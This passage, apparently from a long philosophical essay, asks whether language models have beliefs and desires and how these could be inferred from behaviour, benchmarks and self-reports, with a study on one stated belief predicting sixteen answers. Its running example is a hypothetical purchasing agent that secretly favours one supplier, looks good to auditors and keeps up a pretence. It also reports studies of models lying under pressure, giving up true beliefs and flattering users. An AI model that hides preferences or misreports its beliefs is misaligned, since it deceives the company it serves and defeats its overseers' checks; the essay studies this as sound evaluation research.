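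Dennett accepts that the method is circular. If we found strange creatures on a distant planet, we would attribute to them the beliefs that make their actions appropriate to their desires, and the desires that make their actions appropriate to their beliefs. He grounds these attributions in the creatures' evident needs, the regularities in their behaviour and the assumption that natural selection has designed them well. Training, the counterpart of natural selection for a language model, provides weaker grounds. Creatures that seek their own destruction leave few descendants, but training won't correct an agent that favours supplier A for a bad reason if the people who rate its answers never notice.

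### Radical interpretation

Interpreting a speaker is harder, because the interpreter must also work out what the words mean. Donald Davidson called this task radical interpretation when the interpreter starts from nothing. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argued that the evidence cannot include details of the speaker's beliefs and intentions, so a theory has to supply beliefs and meanings together. Chisholm had seen that each definition needed the others, and Davidson proposed to solve for all of them at once.

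Suppose someone shouts "Ionlay!" (David Lewis's word) whenever a lion appears. The shout might mean that a lion is there or, if the speaker has very poor eyesight, that a goat is there. Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter should prefer the meanings that make the speaker right about more things, and so should take "Ionlay!" to be about lions.

To apply the principle of charity, the interpreter must already know which sentences the speaker holds true. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* describes Davidson's solution, which is to observe which of two sentences the speaker would rather have true. Patterns in these choices let the interpreter identify the speaker's expression for "not both X and Y", which is enough to define "and", "or" and "not". The interpreter can then use decision theory to work out the speaker's degrees of belief, and charity to work out what the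 sentences mean.

Lewis gave his interpreter much more to work with. The interpreter starts with all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including the mass and charge of every particle in him, his physical history and the causes of his movements. The interpreter must then work out Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed both in our language and in Karl's, and the meanings of Karl's sentences. Lewis used this interpreter to dramatise the question of how the physical facts *determine* the mental ones, and did not intend the task as a practical one.

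Chalmers points out that Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to work from, while Lewis's can also use physical facts about what is inside the person. Chalmers adds a version for AI, in which the interpreter starts with a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. This thought experiment is closer to a real task for AI systems than for humans, because developers have nearly complete computational facts about their own models, while nobody has complete physical facts about a human being.

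Solving Lewis's problem takes constraints as well as facts, because nothing in the facts is labelled "belief". Lewis took these constraints from common sense. The Rationalization Principle says that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, so that no alternative has higher expected utility than the action he takes. The refined Principle of Charity gives Karl the beliefs we would have formed from his evidence, using roughly our way of learning from evidence, and the desires we would have had with his beliefs, starting from roughly our basic values. A cruder version would give him our own beliefs and desires wherever possible, even though he has had different experiences. Lewis allows for some variation, since Karl may generalise too hastily or like raw eel. Four further principles concern language. For example, Karl should normally be disposed to say what he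 believes, unless he has some reason to deceive or keep a secret.

The principle of charity, which attributes to an agent the beliefs and values a person would have in its place, is hard to apply to a language model. The model's evidence is trillions of words of text, much of it false or fictional, followed by a prompt, and nobody knows what a person would believe given that evidence. Basic values are no easier to attribute, because the model has never had human needs such as food or company.

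Unlike Davidson, Lewis also wanted to work out Karl's attitudes first, using everything Karl does and counting speech as just more behaviour, and then work out what his sentences mean. He thought Davidson paid too much attention to language and too little to what people do without it. A chatbot that only produces text provides almost no evidence to use in Lewis's first step. The purchasing agent is a better subject, because it also places orders, and an order costs the company money whatever the agent's words mean.

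Lewis was confident that the constraints leave no serious choice between interpretations. If someone proved that two very different solutions both satisfied every known constraint perfectly, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later said he had stated the problem too individualistically, as though Karl were the only one of his kind. For an AI model, it is unclear whether its kind consists of its own copies, other language models or the people who wrote its training text.

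### Interpretationism about language models

Dennett and Davidson inspired interpretationism, which Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). Under their definition, quoted by Smolin and Wilder, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions sufficiently well by assuming that it is rational and has them. A system can meet this definition without being conscious.

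In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use interpretationism to argue that language models have beliefs and goals. They argue against a view they call bibliotechnism and trace to the psychologist Alison Gopnik. On this view, a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, that passes on what people have written and has no beliefs of its own.

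A photocopied page from a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the biographer did, and the copier needs no thoughts about him. Lederman and Mahowald call such meaning derivative, and they argue that a machine can also write new sentences whose meaning is derivative. A simple program that swaps names could turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false and perhaps new but still meaningful, because its words and structure come from human text. A language model does something similar on a much larger scale, because it is sensitive to whether its training text makes sense.

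New names are harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it is unlikely that anyone had used it for him before, so the model probably didn't copy the reference from its training text. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, so the things it names are new too. Lederman and Mahowald did not systematically test whether models can do this. They assumed that models could and asked what would follow.

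A bibliotechnist could reply that the name refers because of some human's intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald consider whose intentions these might be. One possibility is the people who rate answers during training, but a model without this training could plausibly do the same task. Another is the model's creators, but a team that built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are would not have intended it to refer to anyone. A third is the user who writes the prompt, but a random generator could produce the same prompt by chance. They find the reader the most promising candidate, but a reader can just as easily understand meaningless words formed in sand by the wind.

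A simpler explanation is that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, which would also predict how it answers further questions about Starlight. According to interpretationism, behaviour that such a hypothesis explains well is direct evidence that the model has intentions. Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that anyone who gives interpretationism some probability should become more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They add that having these states doesn't imply much intelligence, since rabbits and spiders have them too.

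The argument is persuasive against the comparison with a library, but the word "intended" may be too strong. A model writes one token at a time and could produce the name before anything has determined whom it refers to. To test this, an investigator could generate the rest of the answer a hundred times from the point just after "Marion Starlight". If all hundred answers described Robespierre, it would be reasonable to say that the model had him in mind. If some described Danton, the reference would have been determined later, as the description became more specific.

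### Why the behaviour should continue

We can attribute a desire that fits past behaviour to almost anything. For example, we could say that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground. Lederman and Mahowald rule out this explanation by requiring a good explanation to be simpler than its rivals and to make accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never occur. Gravity is at least as simple an explanation of the apple's fall and predicts more. But when someone buys coffee, an explanation that mentions their desire for coffee is far simpler than one that describes their cells.

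Critics can object that accurate prediction doesn't explain why the behaviour should stay the same in a new situation. Suppose auditors check every purchase for a year, and the agent always chooses the cheapest supplier. It may want to save money, or it may want its record to look good to the auditors. Both hypotheses fit every purchase. An interpretationist can reply that only one of them is true, because an agent that would overspend without auditors does not want to save money. But then the truth of the attribution depends on how the agent would behave without auditors, which nobody has observed.

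With people, we have other reasons to expect continuity, because we share a biology with them and have long experience of others like them. Dennett could appeal to natural selection, but that gives us reason to expect good responses only in common situations. A language model's training similarly gives us reason to expect good responses in situations like those it was trained on, and much less reason in others. A representationalist can add that if the same internal state drives the agent's choices with and without auditors, we have a reason to expect the same choices. This isn't a guarantee, since another state may take over when the auditors leave.

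The objection therefore shows that a good record can establish little, even for someone who accepts interpretationism, but it doesn't refute interpretationism as an account of what belief is. The best test from outside is to predict behaviour in situations that differ from those used to form the hypothesis.

### Different beliefs, the same choices

Some differences in belief and desire make no difference to choice at all. In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is

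EU(a) = Σ p(s) u(a, s)

where *s* stands for each possible state of the world, p(s) is the agent's credence in that state, and u(a, s) is the utility of taking the action if that state obtains. Credence and utility enter only through their product. If another pair, p′ and u′, has the same products, it gives every action the same value and therefore predicts the same choices.

For the purchasing agent there are two states: either A is cheaper or B is. Suppose the agent gets no utility from picking the wrong supplier. Two very different agents will then make the same choice:

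| | Fair agent | Agent that favours A |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that A is cheaper | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Utility of picking A when A is cheaper | 1 | 4 |
| Utility of picking B when B is cheaper | 1 | 0.25 |
| Expected utility of picking A | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |
| Expected utility of picking B | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 |

The fair agent picks A because A is probably cheaper. The other agent thinks B is probably cheaper, but it also picks A because it values a correct choice of A sixteen times as much as a correct choice of B. Many other pairs of credences and utilities lead to the same choice. For any new credences p′ that give each state some probability, we can set u′(a, s) = u(a, s) p(s) / p′(s), which keeps each product of credence and utility the same.

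New information will not reveal which agent the company has, as long as the two agents agree on how strongly each piece of news supports each supplier. Suppose the company tells the agent something that is eight times as likely if B is cheaper than if A is. The fair agent's odds that A is cheaper fall from 4:1 to 1:2, and it switches to B. The other agent's odds fall from 1:4 to 1:32. Its expected utilities are now 4/33 for A and 8/33 for B, so it switches as well. Both agents change their choice once the news favours B by more than four to one.

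A side bet could help reveal what an agent believes. If the agent can win €10 by correctly naming the cheaper of two suppliers, its choice shows which one it thinks is more likely to be cheaper, provided that €10 is worth the same to it whichever supplier is cheaper.

Charity also helps to decide between the two agents. Suppose the quotations are four times as likely if A is cheaper. The fair agent must then have started with even odds, while the other must have started almost certain, at sixteen to one, that B was cheaper. Lewis's principle counts against such a strange starting point. But *Radical interpretation and decision theory* objects that to apply this principle, the interpreter must already know what evidence Karl has received and how he would weigh it. The company knows which quotations it sent, but not what the model read about the two suppliers in pretraining. If the model read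 a thousand complaints about A's prices, it would be quite reasonable for it to start out almost certain that B was cheaper.

Even if the two agents will always buy the same things, the difference between them matters to the company because it may want to change the agent. Retraining that removed the agent's fondness for A, without changing its beliefs, would make the biased agent switch to B and leave the fair agent as it was. The difference also affects whether "A is probably cheaper" is an honest answer. An interpreter who sees only choices can't detect the difference, because choices never reveal a belief or a desire separately.

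*Radical interpretation and decision theory* makes this point against Lewis and Davidson in general. Both relied on a theorem by Ethan Bolker for the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey. The theorem shows that if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, we can find credences and utilities that represent them. But it doesn't give a unique set of credences. Imagine that Karla would like both of these to be true:

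- It will snow in London in December, and I will have a successful career.
- It will snow in Copenhagen in December, and I will have a successful career.

She may well think the second is more likely, but all her preferences fit both a set of credences and utilities on which it is more likely and another on which the first is.

Decision theorists have found ways to get unique credences, but each creates a problem for an interpreter. Leonard Savage's theory requires preferences about actions that lead to the same result whatever happens, and some of these actions are impossible. For example, one would need to have the same consequence whether a meteorite killed everyone or humanity survived for another 200,000 years. James Joyce adds facts about which of two things the person is more confident of, but these facts are what the interpreter was trying to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences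 between conditional sentences, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". We can let Karla choose between two meals, but her choice won't reveal which of these conditionals she would prefer to be true. A researcher can ask a language model which it would prefer, but the evidence then comes from its answer and depends on what that answer means.

The argument assumes that there is a fact about what Karla believes. Davidson could reply that the different interpretations are like Fahrenheit and Celsius, two ways of describing the same thing. That comparison works for changes in the scale of utility, which make no difference, but it is much less convincing when the interpretations disagree about whether an agent is honest. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) applies the same worry to Chalmers's proposal for "thought logging", a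 system that would record an AI's beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. If several incompatible records fit equally well, the log's contents will depend on the interpreter's choices. The paper concludes that we must either give up interpretationism here or defend much stricter constraints on interpretation.

### When the agent may be irrational

So far we have assumed that the agent maximises expected utility, but real agents make mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied what an observer can infer without knowing how rational an agent is. They focused on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns what people want by observing them, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

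They describe an agent with three objects. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, which stands for how much the agent wants it. A planner is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, and it contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes:

planner(reward function) = policy

Suppose an observer knows an agent's policy perfectly and wants to infer its reward function and its planner, the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy.

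Suppose the purchasing agent always orders from A. Each of these combinations fits perfectly:

| Planner | Reward function | Resulting picture of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for ordering from A, 0 otherwise | Perfectly rational, and wants exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for ordering from A, 0 otherwise | Perfectly irrational, and dislikes everything it does |
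| Always orders from A, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Tries to save money but trusts familiar names too much | Positive for saving money | A well-meaning buyer with a bias |

The observed behaviour gives no reason to prefer the last row, though most people would want to consider it seriously. Seeing the agent in more situations won't help, because the observer in the theorem already knows what the agent would do in all of them. Two better-known problems in the field are different. Multiplying every reward by ten only changes the scale, and if two reward functions happen to recommend the same actions in one environment, we can observe a rational agent in others to tell them apart.

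When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists normally prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. No combination of planner and reward function can be much simpler than the policy, since running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. But each of the first three combinations in the table can be written with only a few more lines of code than the policy itself, so all three are close to the minimum complexity.

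The realistic combination is probably longer, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to affect what people will pay. A full account would have to explain, for instance, why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the three strange combinations. It also can't distinguish a realistic combination from its exact opposite, in which the agent wants the reverse of everything and plans to get the reverse of what it wants, because writing down the opposite requires little more than adding two minus signs.

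The theorem about planners is certain, but the other two claims are less so. The claim that strange combinations are simple depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the realistic combination is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic combinations are more complex, based partly on how much people disagree about what is rational.

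The consequences could be serious for a machine that acts on what it infers. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall. They compare the problem to David Hume's claim that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts the problem with choosing between two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data can change the theories' relative probability, but we can use either one to make predictions. A helper has to know whether an agent has certain preferences or the opposite ones, because it has to choose which to satisfy.

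But people judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which come from neither simplicity nor observation. Lewis's principles of charity and rationalization are good examples. They rule out the agent that dislikes everything it does, so the theorem is not a counterexample to Lewis's credo. It does show that his principles determine much of the interpretation, and that behaviour settles only what they leave open.

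People developed these assumptions by judging other people. If a colleague pays too much for paper once, we call it a slip, because we know how tired people get and what colleagues usually want. Nobody has comparable experience with AI agents, so if one pays too much in three orders out of a hundred, it could be a slip, a bias from training or a preference for whatever those three orders had in common.

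### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder asked a narrower question that they could test. If a model has a degree of belief about something, that belief should affect everything the model says and does about it, so an observer who has seen some of the model's responses should be able to predict the rest.

They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the models read profiles of real patients who might have chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Every case had a yes-or-no question to answer, such as whether the patient had the disease.

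For each case, Smolin and Wilder obtained sixteen outputs from each model. Three were assessments of probability: a number, a choice among five ranges and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One came without further instructions, and the other twelve came with instructions about when to say yes. These instructions were grouped so that those within each group should lead a rational agent to the same choice. For example, a model might be told that it should screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%, that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one, or that a bet on disease wins two points if right and loses one if wrong.

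Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all sixteen outputs by one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For each type of decision, they used the formula

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β logit(z)

Here *a* = 1 means that the model says yes, and logit(z) is ln(z / (1 − z)), the logarithm of the odds. The number β must be positive and determines how sharply the chance of a yes rises with the belief. Together, α and β set the threshold, the degree of belief at which yes and no are equally likely. Both numbers are the same for all patients or games, so only *z* can vary from case to case. A further rule is that the model's stated probability should equal *z* on average.

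Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to some of the cases and tested it on others they had set aside. They inferred *z* from the model's probability assessments and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance index of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with general capability. Allowing two hidden numbers or a more flexible formula made no detectable difference.

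The most interesting tests concern new situations. To predict a decision of a kind that the formula had never been fitted to, Smolin and Wilder used the threshold τ implied by the instruction:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

They fitted this to two ways of giving instructions and tested it on the third, did the same with the three domains, and then did both at once. For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate. The predictions scored close to 1 on a measure that is equivalent to the concordance index for yes-or-no outputs, and they accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, they were significantly less accurate than before. This sort of evidence is needed to answer the objection about new situations, but the change was modest because every test was a short question with a single decision. The subject varied widely, from kidney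 disease to Werewolf, but who was watching and what the model stood to gain stayed the same.

Weaker models were also affected by how a question was framed. Many required a higher probability to say yes to a bet than to an equivalent instruction in another form, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even a weaker model can have degrees of belief that influence all its outputs, without holding them as probabilities that it compares with a threshold. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other outputs combined.

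Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which a model gave a readable answer to all sixteen prompts, which could make some models look more coherent than they are. This excluded almost no cases for GPT-5.6 Terra but 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, and those may have been the cases in which Llama behaved least coherently.

The results are good evidence that capable models are coherent, because a model that made up a new opinion for each question could not produce them. A similar test could show that the purchasing agent has a stable belief about the prices. It would not by itself distinguish the fair agent from the one that favours A, because the formula for decisions has the same gap as decision theory. If we add a constant to logit(z) in every case and reduce α to compensate, all the predicted decisions stay the same. The fair agent has a credence of 0.8 and picks A whenever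 its credence is above 0.5. The other has a credence of 0.2 and picks A whenever its credence is above 1/17, or about 0.06. Expressed as odds, the second agent's credence and threshold are both one-sixteenth of the fair agent's, so the formula fits the two agents equally well.

Smolin and Wilder close this gap by assuming that the model's stated probabilities match its beliefs on average, which fixes the scale of *z*, and that the model adopts the preferences given in the prompt. On that scale, GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions changed close to the thresholds in its instructions. If its real beliefs were different, it would have to misstate its probabilities and depart from its instructions by matching amounts, across all the ways of asking. That would be a strange coincidence in a model with no apparent interest in whether a stranger has kidney disease. But for an agent that secretly preferred supplier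 A, the false probability and the biased choice would serve the same purpose. If such an agent were consistent enough, it would do well on the test, and *z* would measure the belief it was pretending to have.

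## What a model's answers are evidence of

An agent that could keep up a pretence across sixteen kinds of question could also keep it up when someone simply asks what it believes. Asking is still the cheapest test available, and most people who use a chatbot never try another. We can take a stated answer at face value if it meets four conditions:

1. The words mean what they seem to mean.
2. The model has a stable state for the answer to report.
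3. The model has access to that state, so that the state itself helps to cause the answer.
4. The report is sincere.

Suppose the company asks the purchasing agent whether it wants supplier A to win, and the agent says no. The agent may mean something narrower by "want" than the company does. It may have no settled attitude to A. It may have a preference for A that doesn't affect what it says about itself, much as people can be biased without knowing it. Or it may be hiding the preference. To test whether the agent has access to its own preferences, a researcher has to compare its answer with the internal state it describes, not just ask more questions. But outsiders can go some way towards testing what the agent means, whether its attitude is stable and whether its answer is sincere.

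### Meaning and intention

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions. On their view, the agent's "no" has no meaning.

In their main example, a woman called Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks she has seen an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that Sita still said something false, because she meant the animal. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners naturally understood it differently. Intentions also determine whom "she" refers to, and whether "Malik is quite tall" compares Malik with other five-year-olds or with everyone. Hattiangadi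 and Schoubye then extend the point to all words, because any string of sounds or letters could belong to countless possible languages and a speaker has to be using one of them.

These intentions need not be conscious. Sita has one if her thought about an animal explains why she said "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that a language model has nothing similar. It processes tokens, which often aren't meaningful units. The token "bat" has the same vector whether the text is about cricket or caves. Training teaches the model only to predict tokens, and the same type of network can be trained on proteins or brain scans, so nothing in the network indicates that its vectors stand for words.

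On this view, readers find the output meaningful because they pretend a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz" meaning. We could read an ant's trail in the sand the same way if it happened to look like Sita's sentence.

The argument about vectors is weak. "Bat" starts with the same vector in every text, but attention then adds information from the surrounding words. The activations that influence the next word can therefore differ between a text about cricket and one about caves. The claim that a model trained to predict tokens can intend only to predict them is another case of Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy.

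Externalists also reject the premise that meaning requires such intentions. They hold that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example from Mandelkern and Linzen, in which Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false. But when she repeats the claim, she is still talking about Peano, because she has taken the name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model trained on that community's text can refer to him in the same way.

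Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention too. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, and so isn't talking about the emperor when using it. Mandelkern and Linzen think any intention required is very slight, roughly an intention to take part in the community's language. They admit they have no clear argument that models can have this intention, but they see none that models can't. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that such a general intention wouldn't determine which kind of bat someone means.

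Another externalist theory, from Cappelen and Dever, does not require intentions. A name refers to the main causal source of the information that the system associates with it from training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the main source for that name is a famous boxer, then on this theory a chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to a theory that considers only training, but it is less of a problem if the conversation can also help to fix the reference, as it does for the purchasing agent, which gets the name "A" from a quotation that A sent.

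Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a further argument against meaning inherited from the training text. They imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but completely different meanings. A model trained on that community's text would plausibly end up with the same weights and give the same answers as one trained on English, so they conclude that the model cannot be sensitive to meaning. But a photocopier isn't sensitive to meaning either, since it would make identical copies of the two communities' books, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. They would point out, correctly, that a photocopier preserves the text whereas a model writes something new, but this doesn't make the photocopier any more sensitive to meaning than the model.

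Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion is right, the company can still treat the agent's answers as evidence. They agree that people can gain knowledge by giving ersatz meanings to a model's output, and something can be evidence without having linguistic meaning, as tree rings are evidence of drought. Their conclusion would matter more for judging the agent's honesty. If the agent asserts nothing, it cannot lie, and the company would have to call its "no" misleading rather than dishonest. The company would still need to know which internal state produced the answer.

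### Beliefs under pressure

Some human beliefs are very hard to give up because so many other beliefs depend on them. Someone who stopped believing the Earth is round would also have to revise their beliefs about time zones, navigation and astronomy. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether language models resist giving up such beliefs, using five propositions: that two plus two is four, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

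Each conversation began with a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat, which the model rejected. The researchers then tried to get the model to back down without giving any evidence for the claim. In some messages, they argued that the model could not claim to know anything because it only repeats its training data. In others, they appealed to friendship and asked it to trust the user over its training. In a third group they used the model's earlier concessions against it, and in a fourth they criticised how it was arguing. They counted a model as having "capitulated" if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement, but not if it only said that it was not certain.

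Sokol and colleagues tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, and got all of them to give in. The earlier models typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to their relationship with the user were enough for all eight. GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat and described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp. Some of the newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals and gave in only to longer arguments about how they could know anything.

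This finding is less damaging than it sounds. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as having capitulated if it did so even once, so the results don't show how often models give in. They did not test people, or compare these propositions with less important facts. The model may also have been going along with the user. One message demanded that it state the false claim without caveats, and a tired person might comply without changing their mind. The researchers excluded openly hypothetical answers, but acknowledge that a model can pretend without saying so.

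Models' answers are more stable under ordinary questioning. Smolin and Wilder found that a capable model's stated probability predicts most of its other responses, which is hard to explain without some stable state. A belief may therefore stay the same across many ways of asking, yet change when someone is determined to change it. The purchasing agent could well meet such a person, because supplier A's sales staff have a reason to keep arguing. An auditor should ask the question in a new conversation, before anyone has argued with the agent about it.

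### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

Under pressure, some models defended a claim while conceding that they did not know it was true. This resembles the philosopher G. E. Moore's puzzle about why it is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence could be true, since it often rains without our knowing. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao et al., 2026) tested whether language models understand this connection.

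In one study, twelve models judged whether an imaginary speaker called Robin made sense when saying sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". The models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference, but changing the situation made a large one. When Robin was reading "The side gate is closed" from a school worksheet and then adding a comment, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with the models' reasoning switched on and by 40 with it off. For ordinary sentences, it rose by only 6 points with reasoning on and 15 with it off. The models could evidently distinguish asserting a sentence from reading it aloud.

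Zheng and colleagues then investigated whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about Robin's state of mind. They used a theory of communication in which a listener works out a speaker's situation from what the speaker would say in each possible situation:

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each of twelve situations. Separately, it rated how likely each situation was, given what Robin had said. If the model used its own idea of a speaker when interpreting Robin, the two sets of ratings would be consistent.

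Most models' predictions of what a speaker would say did not match their explanations of what the speaker had said. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but does not believe it. Most of the models expected Robin to say that the skywalk was *not* safe, in line with the rule that people should assert only what they believe. Yet when Robin said "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is", the same models accepted this situation as a possible explanation, even though they would not have expected Robin to say that in it. Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned before answering. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning on some of the tests. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models seem to have learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences and to apply a remembered rule.

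All these answers were about Robin, so they don't show whether a model's own assertions match its beliefs. But they affect how an auditor should interpret the answer to a common follow-up question. If the purchasing agent has said that A is the cheapest and the auditor asks whether it really believes this, "yes" is the only reply that avoids Moore's paradox, so a model that has learned the rule will say yes whether or not it has a stable belief about the prices.

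### Role-play, flattery and learned self-description

A model can fail to report its beliefs without any plan to deceive. If its instructions describe it as a sales representative for company A, it may praise A's prices as an actor would. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, argues that even on the theory of mind most favourable to them, language models have few mental states and can perform just one kind of intentional action. If that action is something like giving a suitable reply, "sincere" may be the wrong word for any of their answers. Different replies suit a sales pitch and an audit, so a model could change its answer between the two without meaning to mislead anyone.

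Another problem is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. According to Sokol and colleagues, research by Sharma and others found it throughout models trained on human ratings, probably because the raters preferred agreeable answers. If a manager remarks that A always has the best prices and the agent agrees, the company has learned very little. A simple check is to make the opposite remark in a new conversation, since an agent that agrees both times is repeating the manager's opinion.

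Training can also teach a model what to say about itself. Suppose the fine-tuning examples include conversations in which someone asks the model whether it has feelings, preferences or goals, and the answer is always "I have no preferences of my own". A model trained on these examples will probably say this whether or not it has preferences, so its answer is mainly evidence of what its developers chose to put in them. The answer is neither a lie nor a report, since the model need not have compared it with any internal state. The same is true of a model trained to say that it has rich feelings.

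### Comparing answers with and without pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy in *The MASK Benchmark*. Many earlier honesty tests checked only whether a model's answers were true, so a model could improve its score by learning more facts. MASK compares what a model says under pressure with what it says without pressure.

The benchmark has about 1,500 examples. Each has a proposition with a known answer (such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%), a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, and neutral questions about the same fact. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure. Some prompts ask the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, to invent statistics or to stand by something false it said earlier. Others privately give the model the facts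 and encourage it to tell the user something else.

Usually, the model answers the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no propositions it also answers two related questions. If its answers are consistent, Ren and colleagues treat them as its belief. A second language model then classifies each response by which version of the proposition it supports. The response counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief. Evasive replies do not count as lies, nor do responses where the model has no consistent belief.

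Ren and colleagues tested thirty models. They list lie rates for ten, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. None of the leading models they compared was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. These models are now old, but the pattern across them is still of interest. In a set of 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate about facts (a correlation of 0.87) but tended to be *less* honest under pressure (−0.60).

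Ren and colleagues checked the method by having people label 150 examples by hand. These labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, after it had answered, whether it had lied, wording the question to remove the pressure, for instance by taking the model out of its role. Its replies agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest.

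MASK measures only whether two sets of answers disagree. To call the disagreement a lie, we have to assume that the neutral answers are sincere and that the model meant to mislead. Ren and colleagues wrote situations in which someone could plausibly use the answer to deceive, but they did not test whether the model intended to. People also dispute whether a model is lying when it says false things in an assigned role. The sincerity of the neutral answers is easier to accept, since a model has no obvious reason to misstate the poverty rate when no one is pressing it. But if the purchasing agent secretly wants A to win, it has a reason to answer "Which supplier is cheapest?" falsely even without pressure. It would name A in both cases, and the benchmark would record it as honest but mistaken.

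### Saying and choosing

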